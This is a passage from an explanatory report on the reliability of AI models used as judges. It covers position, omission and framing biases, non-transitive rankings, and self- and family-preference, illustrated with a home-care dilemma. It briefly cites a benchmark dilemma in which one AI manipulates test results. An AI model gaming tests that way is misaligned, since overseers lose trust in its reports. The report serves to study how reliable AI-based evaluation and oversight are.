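A developer can run the same check on many pairs. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. On 82 it picks the same action both times, on 12 it picks whichever action comes first, and on 6 whichever comes second. The baseline for the 82% is 50%, because a judge that chose at random would pick the same action both times on about half the pairs. A judge that always picked the first action would never do so. Passing the test doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since a judge that always picked the longer action would be consistent on all 100 pairs.

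The same results can look much better when measured by position bias, the distance from 50% in how often a judge picks the first position. This judge picked the first position in 106 of its 200 verdicts, or 53%, so its position bias is only 3 points. Yet order decided 18 pairs. Of these, 12 went to the first position and 6 to the second, so the 6 offset half of the 12. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias this way for 21 judges of chat responses and found values from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Leaving ties aside, 19.2 points means that order decided at least 38% of Qwen's pairs. Gemini's 0.2 could mean that order rarely decided its verdicts, or that it often did but favored each position about equally.

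A judge's verdict can flip even when the order stays the same. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts on identical prompts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one. Random flips should favor each position about equally often. With 18 flips, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would happen by chance about 24% of the time, so the 100 pairs show that this judge is inconsistent but not that it prefers the first position. Testing more pairs would help, as would running each order twice to measure how often the judge changes its answer without a swap.

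Good repeatability doesn't rule out position bias either, because a judge that always picks the first action would give the same verdict each time the comparison is rerun in the same order. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for giving the same verdicts on repeated runs, despite position biases of 19.2 and 12.5 points.

An AI judge can reverse many of its verdicts when the two options swap places. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner. The share of pairs on which they picked the same position both times ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, slightly above the 50% expected from random choice. The preferred position also varies. Earlier studies mostly found a preference for the first option, but in *BayesJudge*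 (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first on just one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 68 and 38.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency depends heavily on how close the two options are. A high flip rate is therefore less alarming when the options are nearly equal in quality, since either choice would do little harm. This is less reassuring for a discernment model, because two actions can be close overall and still have very different consequences for the people involved, as when one of them, such as telling the daughter, can't be undone.

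In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to judging actions, because the options were plans. They took 1,858 experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. The judge had to pick the sounder plan. Claude Opus 5 did so in both orders for 77.9% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single verdicts but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, which implies it was right in just one order for about 46% of pairs and wrong in both for about 11%. The researchers had removed pairs that were easy for several models, so these error rates would be lower on an ordinary mix.

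A separate model checked Opus 4.6's explanations for its correct verdicts in these one-order cases and found that 92.0% identified the planted flaw, so the verdicts were mostly not lucky guesses. The correct verdict usually came when the sound plan was first. Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading the flawed plan first distorts how the model judges the other one. In one example, a model wrote that excluding certain failures from the results "raises a red flag", then, with the order reversed, that the same exclusion dealt with the problem "perfectly". A convincing explanation in one order therefore doesn't remove the need to try the other.

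*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found a stronger position bias in people than in AI agents when both chose from randomly ordered lists of titles. But picking from a long list is a different task from comparing two actions, and people may not read the whole list.

### What averaging repairs and what it hides

The usual remedy is to average the scores from the two orders, as in the earlier GRAM example, where 0.62 and 0.48 became 0.55. This removes a consistent bias towards one position. But a judge that gave 0.95 and 0.15 would also average 0.55, and a developer who saw only the average could not tell the two judges apart.

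Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, keeps two numbers for each pair of forms. Applied to order, with *p*₁ as the probability of choosing an action when it comes first and *p*₂ when it comes second, they are

stance = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

pull = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Both judges have a stance of 0.10 in favour of telling the daughter, but the first has a pull of 0.14 and the second a pull of 0.80, so the second judge's verdict depends mostly on the order in which the two actions are presented.

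Huang also fits a curve that explains when the pull appears:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± *m*) / *s*))

Here θ is the model's underlying preference, *m* is the pull of the format, and *s* is how gradually the model moves from one choice to the other. If *m*/*s* = 2, a close pair with θ/*s* = 0.5 gives 0.92 in one order and 0.18 in the other. Their average of 0.55 favors the same action as the underlying preference but understates the preference, which would be 0.62 without the pull. On an easy pair with θ/*s* = 6, both orders give at least 0.98, so the same pull is barely visible. A developer who runs the swap test only on easy pairs could conclude that a very susceptible judge is robust.

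If the judge returns only a winner or "equal", averaging its verdicts over both orders can hide a bias toward the action listed first. A judge with that bias gives each action one vote, which looks like a tie. A judge that answers "equal" both times also produces a tie, but that may be the correct verdict if the principles don't separate the actions. A developer should therefore record the two results separately.

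### Yes, no and doing nothing

A developer could avoid listing two actions by asking a yes/no question, such as "Should the assistant tell the daughter?", but this format has its own bias, toward "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" has given no usable advice.

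Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found both this yes–no bias and a strong omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The first gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people. On the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did and also leaned towards "no". The second study used logically equivalent rewordings and 474 new participants, and the third used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Both biases persisted in the models, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. People showed a smaller omission bias than the models and no systematic yes–no bias.

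The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. This suggests that training a model to be a good chatbot can introduce the biases, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

Omission bias is the greater concern for a discernment model, since a choice between two actions doesn't have to involve the words "yes" and "no". Booking a call for tomorrow leaves things mostly as they are tonight, and a judge might choose it partly for that reason. To test for this, a developer could rewrite the case so that the agency's system will notify the daughter automatically unless the assistant stops it. If the judge then switches to letting the daughter be notified, its first verdict probably depended on a preference for inaction that isn't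 in the three home-care principles.

The yes–no bias has several causes. When a model answers "yes", it is agreeing with a proposal, choosing a particular word, and often choosing the option printed first. Huang separated these by asking whether models approved or opposed the same course of action, changing which answer came first, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang also used numerical ratings to measure each model's stance separately. The study covered 20 dilemmas and ten models in 23 reasoning settings, for a total of 1.35 million trials. In the table, 1 is the largest possible bias, and negative numbers show a bias towards "no" or the option printed last.

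| Model, reasoning off | Overall yes–no effect | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Separate pull towards agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

A developer whose only test was flipping the question would reject Sonnet 4.5 and accept Luna. Yet Luna had the strongest tendency on the panel to agree with the position stated in the question, whether that was approving or opposing the action, and it showed the same tendency with other sets of labels. "Is telling the daughter better than booking the nurse?" may lead a model to agree because it presents one action as the proposal. "Which action fits the principles better?" favors neither and is probably safer, though Huang did not test comparative questions.

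Huang's remedy was to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model record which course it had chosen. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite choices. The recorded decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings. A discernment model could give its verdict the same way, but the swap test would still be needed because the prompt has to present the two actions in some order.

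The labels on the options can affect a comparison. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" alone altered models' answers. They concluded that biases in how earlier studies presented the options had undermined those studies' findings about models' moral judgements.

### The same facts told differently

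Whoever describes a case to the judge can report the same event in the first person ("I found out that my client had skipped her medicine") or the third person ("A care worker found out that a client had skipped her medicine").

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how much such choices matter. They took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum behind *Scruples*, and a language model rewrote them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail altered 7.5% of verdicts. The models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of unchanged cases, so most of that is ordinary noise. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%, which is well above the noise.

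Part of this larger effect may come from the change in style rather than the change in narrator. The point-of-view versions also removed the forum's own vocabulary, which models may associate with particular verdicts. The facts were meant to stay the same, and two reviewers who checked 100 rewritten cases agreed that all kept the central conflict.

Some rewrites added a short remark that favoured one side. Saying that other people blamed the narrator, or that the narrator had behaved this way before, increased the blame placed on the narrator. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often did too. Past behaviour could reasonably affect a judgement about character, so not every change is an error. But when a judge is choosing between two actions, a description that includes someone's opinion of them should be treated with caution.

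The question format had a larger effect than any of the rewrites. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 1,200 cases through three formats. In the first, the model explained its view before giving a verdict. In the second, the instructions were in the system message, a separate message that sets up the model's task. In the third, the model received only the story and replied freely, and another model later assigned the reply to a category. Verdicts from the first two formats matched 67.6% of the time, and verdicts from all three matched only 35.7% of the time.

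These figures overstate the problem for ordinary cases. The researchers sampled equal numbers of each kind of verdict, which gave extra weight to cases where nobody was at fault, and those were the most fragile. The free-form replies were also hard to classify, and two people agreed on the category for only 66.1% of a sample. Still, the 67.6% figure doesn't depend on that classification. If a developer tests a judge in one format and deploys it in another, its verdicts may differ noticeably.

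### Irrelevant stories and pronouns

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* tested the effect of material that should not change a model's moral judgments. The researchers collected 60 short stories and pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as an account of a picnic or a bad smell, and placed them before moral questions. In the two-action tests, the word "later" separated the story from the dilemma. Four models answered without written reasoning, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of the actions.

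On the dilemmas in MoralChoice, where both actions break some moral rule, putting an irrelevant story first changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Even in some clear cases, an unpleasant story made Llama-3.2-3B about 30 points less likely to choose the moral action. But unpleasant stories lowered that probability by at most 9 points compared with neutral ones, so most of Llama's drop seems to come from adding any irrelevant text. The emotion itself mattered more in a test of single judgements, where unpleasant stories made Gemma-3-4B 48 points more likely to call someone's behaviour wrong than no story did, and 53 points more likely than neutral stories did.

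The largest shifts came from models with three or four billion parameters, far smaller than a typical strong judge, but GPT-4.1 was also sensitive. The researchers compare the effect to experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so, though they note that critics dispute such findings. The practical risk for a discernment model is that irrelevant details in a long case file could change its verdict. For example, a home-care record might include a distressing visit from last month that has no bearing on the medicine.

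Pronouns can have a similar effect. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) wrote 550 sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", in 27 versions each that differed only in who the subject was. Nine models labelled each version fair or unfair. Grok 4 Fast, the most accurate model, was 19.6% more likely to label singular third-person sentences about non-binary people as fair and 22.9% more likely to label plural "you" sentences about men as unfair.

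Those are the two extremes of 27 versions, and a typical change mattered less. Grok's accuracy was 77.1% for first-person sentences, 73.9% for second-person and 76.8% for third-person. The gender labels also produced odd sentences, such as "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise", and such a prominent label might lead a model to treat gender as relevant. In the home-care case, a developer can check whether gender affects the verdict by replacing the daughter with a son and the client with a man, since neither change affects any of the three principles.

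### Whether many verdicts form a ranking

With more than two actions, verdicts that each look reasonable can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose that, besides telling the daughter (A) or booking the nurse (B), the assistant could ask the client to phone her own doctor (C). If a judge rates A worse than B and B worse than C, transitivity requires that it also rate A worse than C. If it instead rates C worse than A, the three verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking of the actions can match all three.

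If an agent used such a judge, its choice would depend on the order of the comparisons. If it compares A with B first and then the winner with C, it ends up with C. If it compares B with C first and then the winner with A, it ends up with A, telling the daughter. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in a judge's comparisons of chat responses.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for cycles in moral judgements. They used seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, the model read a one-sentence story about someone violating each principle and chose the worse violation. The researchers used six sets of stories, from the most to the least severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of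 choices per model. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4, all without reasoning, for a total of 60 sets. They read the probabilities of the two answers instead of sampling an answer.

| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| A single ranking, with every choice following it at a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| The same, with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
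| A mixture of rankings, with the model drawing a different one each time | 13 of 60 |

The first result shows that the models' choices clearly have some structure, since deciding all 21 comparisons by coin flip would produce a perfect ranking only about 0.24% of the time. But the structure was weak. Only eight sets passed at 90%, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

The structure also need not reflect moral judgment. If a tester always lists the options in the same order, a judge that always picks the first one will produce a perfect ranking, which will reverse when the tester reverses the order. Something like this seems to have happened with Grok on the fourth set of stories, where it ranked violations of physical care as the worst in one order and the second least bad in the other.

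Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and stories. This count is strict, because even a swap between two neighbouring principles counts as a change. But reversing the order changed whether the choices formed any single ranking in 8 of the 30. GPT-5.2 was again the most stable, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets of stories.

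People do better in comparable tests of transitivity. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier work that found people's moral choices to be transitive once the analysis allowed for some randomness. They also note that people's answers change with the order of the cases, and say it is unclear whether order effects are larger in language models.

### How averaging can create a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, four of the five models now had a single ranking. These four rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last, and they resembled the ranking that most people give. But none of the averaged rankings matched any individual set of choices.

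An invented example shows how this can happen. Each number is the probability that a judge finds the first violation worse than the second.

| Comparison | First set of cases | Second set of cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health against confidences | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Confidences against choices | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Health against choices | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In the first set, health beats confidences, confidences beat choices, and choices beat health. The second set reverses this cycle. Averaging the two sets ranks health first, then confidences, then choices, an order the judge did not follow in either set.

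Averaging the two orders of one pair is still valid, because the case is the same and the order is irrelevant, so the average estimates a single preference. Averaging over different cases assumes that the judge has one ranking for all of them, and it may have good reasons not to. For example, whether a breach of confidence matters more than a risk to health can depend on how severe each is. Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and stories together. Averaging only the two orders within each set of stories would show how much of the instability came from position bias and how much from the stories.

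### Value rankings from two-action dilemmas

The same problem affects attempts to discover a model's values from its choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIRiskDilemmas, a collection of 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated test results, but exposing it would halt promising trials for dying patients. A language model labelled the values behind each action. Whenever the model under test chose an action, that action's values were counted as beating the other action's values. The researchers turned these wins and losses into a ranking of 16 values using Elo ratings, the system used for chess players.

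Judged by their choices, the leading models all ranked privacy first or second. When asked to compare the values in the abstract, however, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked it fourteenth. Chiu and colleagues regard choices as the better guide to behaviour, and found that rankings from choices were more consistent across contexts such as healthcare and education. Several of the values also helped predict risky behaviour on a separate test, so the rankings probably contain real information.

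However, Elo ratings produce a ranking from any set of wins and losses, even one full of cycles. The prompt also described the first action as "to do" and the second as "not to do" in all 3,000 dilemmas, so position, label and inaction always coincided. If a question asks whether to hide the truth, a model with an omission bias will tend to choose not to, and truthfulness will be credited with a win that the bias may have caused. Consistency across contexts can't rule this out, because every context used the same format. Swapping the order would remove the position bias, and rewriting the dilemmas so that honesty required action in some and inaction in others would address the label and omission biases.

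Results also depend on whether the model must choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave 24 models the same dilemmas and value comparisons but let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". When they allowed these answers only in the abstract comparisons, the resulting value rankings matched the models' forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When they allowed these answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few firm choices remained. Versions of Mistral-3-8B declined to choose in nearly every dilemma.

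A model may answer "depends" because it has no preference or because its training encouraged caution, and these results don't show which. Either way, a forced ranking may rest on many choices that the model would not have made freely. An agency that wants to know whether a judge puts health before confidentiality would learn more from its verdicts on actual home-care cases, with "undecided" available, than from a forced ranking.

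Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and repeated the forced choices. This did not reliably bring the choices closer to the ranking, and for Claude models it moved them further away. The researchers cite earlier work in which such instructions improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A judge may therefore follow a short priority order, such as a ranking of the three home-care principles, much better than a long one.

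### Whether reasoning helps

Many of these tests ran without reasoning. Wasson and colleagues turned it off because they needed the probability of the first token. The standard code for AIRiskDilemmas limits most models' answers to 5 tokens, and Nottingham points out in *How to get your LM to give strict, short, decisive outputs* that reasoning models need hundreds. The results could therefore understate how well a judge performs when it reasons before answering.

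In tests so far, reasoning has reduced some biases but not others. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias towards the last-printed answer fell from 0.13 to 0.02 in Huang's study, but its bias about the words "yes" and "no" persisted. GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to agree fell from 0.42 to 0.22, which is still large. Asking for reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the model will do any. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of its answers, so a developer should check how much reasoning the judge did.

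Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning models would each have a position bias below 5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 3.8, but GPT-5.4's was 8.3 and DeepSeek V3.2's was 9.4. The models in *Tampered ML* also reasoned, and even when they chose correctly in both orders, several Claude Opus models wrote more and reported less confidence when the sound plan came second. A home-care judge could likewise book the nurse in both orders but call the decision close in only one, which matters if the agency sends close decisions to a person.

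Chiu and colleagues let models reason for up to 16,000 tokens on AIRiskDilemmas, but this barely changed the models' value rankings. The models' priorities may be stable, or extra reasoning may not remove the effects of a fixed format. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make moral choices more transitive. A developer can test this on a particular judge by adding a third action to existing cases and comparing all three pairs in both orders, which takes six verdicts per case.

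## Favouring options written by the same or a related model

Suppose a GPT model proposed telling the daughter, a Claude model proposed booking the nurse, and the judge is another Claude model. If the judge chooses the nurse, it may have applied the principles well, or it may have favoured text that resembles its own. *Self-preference* means that a judge rates its own text more highly than the text deserves. *Family preference* is the same bias towards text from related models, such as those the same company built on similar data.

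### When authorship can change a verdict

This bias affects the choice only if it favours one action more than the other. If one model wrote both actions in the same style, both will be equally familiar to a judge from its family, and the bias will largely cancel out. This was the case in Constitutional AI, where an earlier version of the assistant wrote both responses.

A judge's bias towards text from its own or a related model doesn't cancel out when an agent compares its own proposal with a care worker's suggestion, or when a developer compares actions from two different models. The bias can also arise when a person writes both actions and asks a chatbot to polish one of them. "Tell the daughter today" might stay as typed, while the other action becomes "Honour the client's confidence and arrange prompt clinical follow-up". A judge related to the chatbot may then prefer the polished action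 partly for its phrasing.

When two options score closely, a small bias towards the judge's own model family can change which one it chooses. In an earlier example, a judge scored telling the daughter at 0.55 after averaging both orders. If 0.067 of that came from this bias, a neutral judge would score it at 0.48 and choose booking the nurse instead. The same bias would not change the choice if the score were 0.90.

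### How much judges favour their own text

A judge that often picks its own answers may simply write better ones, so counting those picks is a poor measure of bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models from four developers answered 620 clinical questions from US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The bias is the average rank an answer got from the other seven models minus the rank it got from the model that wrote it. If the other models place an answer fourth on average and its author places it third, the bias is +1.

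All eight judges favoured their own answers, placing them an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94. Its win rates imply that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's bias was only 0.97, but the others ranked its answers about second, so its bias could not have been much larger. Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest bias, at 0.32. Noise might explain it, because the other judges ranked its answers about seventh, and a judge that ranks partly at random will tend to move a seventh-placed answer up.

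The average bias was about the same (1.26) when the judges had no grading criteria, and about half as large (0.53 to 0.62) when they ranked simulated consultations with patients. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review, so it is unclear whether a model's own ranking or the outside judges' ranking is closer to a doctor's.

Family preference appeared in a similar test. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No judge saw its own text. A judge's support for a family is the average share of a win it gives that family's answers. If the judge picks a different answer when the order is reversed, each side gets half a win.

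| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The differences come from unrounded figures and average 6.7 points. When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi had the same bias. The more obvious calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, makes Qwen look heavily biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4 points). This is misleading because the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst, so the calculation mixes up bias with quality.

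The 6.7-point figure may understate the favouritism, because the judges reversed their choice on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the two options changed, and those pairs count as draws. On the pairs where the judges were consistent, the favouritism was 21.1 points, but those pairs are not representative of the whole set.

Some judges are biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other, out of ten. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline from pairs that other models had written. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time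 against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed no clear bias. Seven of the 20 could not reliably tell a much better answer from a much worse one, so their bias figures mean little.

The baseline in that study corrects for the judge's inconsistency but not for its preferences about qualities such as length. It includes each pair of other models' answers both ways round, so it equals half the share of those pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that prefers long answers but writes short ones will therefore appear to disfavour itself, even if authorship has no effect on its choices.

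Judges don't always favour models that generate text the way they do, either. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) compared ordinary models, which write one token after another, with diffusion models, which can fill in many positions at once. Five of the six judges scored their own answers higher than the other judges' scores would predict, four of them significantly. The average favour was 0.38 points on a ten-point scale. But two judges, DiffusionGemma and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave lower scores to other models that generated text the way they did.

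### The quality objection

Some apparent self-preference is good judgement. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models favour their own answers more, but that much of this preference was for answers that were better. Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on tasks the judge did badly.

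Even when a judge favours its own wrong answer over a better one, the cause may not be self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem will probably also struggle to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control to four earlier experiments. On questions the judge had got wrong, they measured how much probability it gave to its own wrong answer over a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

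On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 65.4%. It gave other models' wrong answers about 42%, and subtracting this control leaves 23.3 points of self-preference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the control reduced the figure from 35.5% to 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

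This is a serious correction to the earlier literature, but the remaining 10.4% is easy to misread because it is an average over judges and tasks. Judges whose self-preference turned negative count as reductions of more than 100%, which offsets judges like Llama-3.3-70B that kept a large bias. The control removed about 89% of the bias on maths and coding but 68% on questions about truthfulness, where the judgement of which answer was better came from another group of models rather than an answer key.

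The medical and family studies instead keep the text fixed and change the judge, so differences in answer quality can't explain the bias. Noise in the judging can't easily explain a bias as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's either. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for blind human verdicts on part of their data, the family effect barely changed. Self-preference looks real but varies between judges, so a developer should measure it for the particular judge instead of relying on an average.

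### Recognition, familiarity and agreement

One proposed cause is that a judge recognises its own text (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). Mahbub and Feng tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), using questions about long reading passages. A judge chose the better of two answers and, in a separate conversation, said which one it had written. When its own answer was wrong, the two choices had a correlation of 0.63. That fits the recognition theory, but it would also fit a judge that simply claims as its own whichever answer it agrees with.

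Another proposed cause is familiarity, because text from a language model's own family tends to be more predictable to it. In the study of four families, judges gave the typical token a probability of about 50% when their own family had written the text and about 25% otherwise. When Awuni and colleagues included this difference in their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the favouritism, because whatever makes a family's text predictable to a judge might also lead the judge to favour it.

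Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. The selections still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Before adjustment, several judges seemed to favour their own selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but most judges scored Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points among the eight judges that used the scale properly. It was 0.18 points when they included the other two, which gave nearly everything the same scores.

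This is encouraging for a discernment model, because choosing story elements resembles choosing an action more than writing an essay does. It suggests that much of the favouritism comes from wording. If so, a judge given two actions in the same plain style should show less of it.

However, a judge may also favour an action because it would have chosen that action itself. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall, but it rose. With no difference in style to go on, the judges seemed to pick the answer they agreed with. On the home-care pair, a model that would book the nurse may judge booking the nurse to be better, whatever the wording of the two actions. This is close to the problem of correlated errors, where the judge and the option writer make the same mistakes.

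### Telling the judge who wrote what

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The judges had scored the selections about equally without labels, but they now gave those labelled as their own about 0.43 points more:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
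|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The true author made almost no difference. Six of the ten judges gave higher scores with "own" labels and lower scores with "other" labels than they gave without labels. In a follow-up with research proposals, "own" labels raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

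Naming specific models had a different effect. When Ansari and colleagues showed the author's name on every medical answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. One possible reason is that a judge may not recognise a name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own, whereas "your own selection" is explicit. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different tasks. Hiding names removes little of the bias, since nearly all of it was present when the judges saw no names.

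The labels in an agent's prompt could bias its choice. The prompt might well describe the options as "your proposed action" and "the supervisor's alternative". A home-care assistant that proposed booking the nurse could then favour that action just because of the label. Calling the options "Action A" and "Action B" avoids the problem with no drawback.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train a smaller model, called a student, on text from a stronger one. The student can pick up the stronger model's habits, and a judge related to the stronger model may then favour the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe three ways in which the judge and the model that generated the training data can be related:

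- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, either because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or because it learned from the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They used the pretrained versions because the chat versions might already have learned traits from other models. The three models that wrote the training answers then judged the trained models against each other on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

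Let WR(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*. The average of the two judges' win rates for that student is

AVG(*i*, *j*) = (WR(*i*, *i*) + WR(*i*, *j*)) / 2

The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds that average, as a share of the average, and takes the mean over the two students:

PLS(*i*, *j*) = ½ × [(WR(*i*, *i*) − AVG(*i*, *j*)) / AVG(*i*, *j*) + (WR(*j*, *j*) − AVG(*j*, *i*)) / AVG(*j*, *i*)]

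Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%. Each student's average win rate is 50%. Each judge puts its own student 10 points above that average, so the score is 10 / 50, or 20%.

| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral students, Arena-Hard | Mistral students, AlpacaEval | Qwen students, Arena-Hard | Qwen students, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
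| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

If the two students are evenly matched, a score of 37.1% means each judge gives its own student about 69% of the wins, while the other judge gives that same student about 31%. The choice of judge would then decide which student looks better.

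The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could mean that both judges were fair or that they share preferences. The formula only measures disagreement between the two judges. If both gave GPT-4o's student 80% of the wins, the score would be zero, even if the student deserved only 50%.

Leakage was weaker when the judge and the data generator were less closely related. Li and colleagues tested this with the Mistral students. The data came from GPT-4o and Gemini, except in the inheritance tests, where it came from models already trained on text from the judges.

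| Relation between judge and data generator | Average score |
|---|---|
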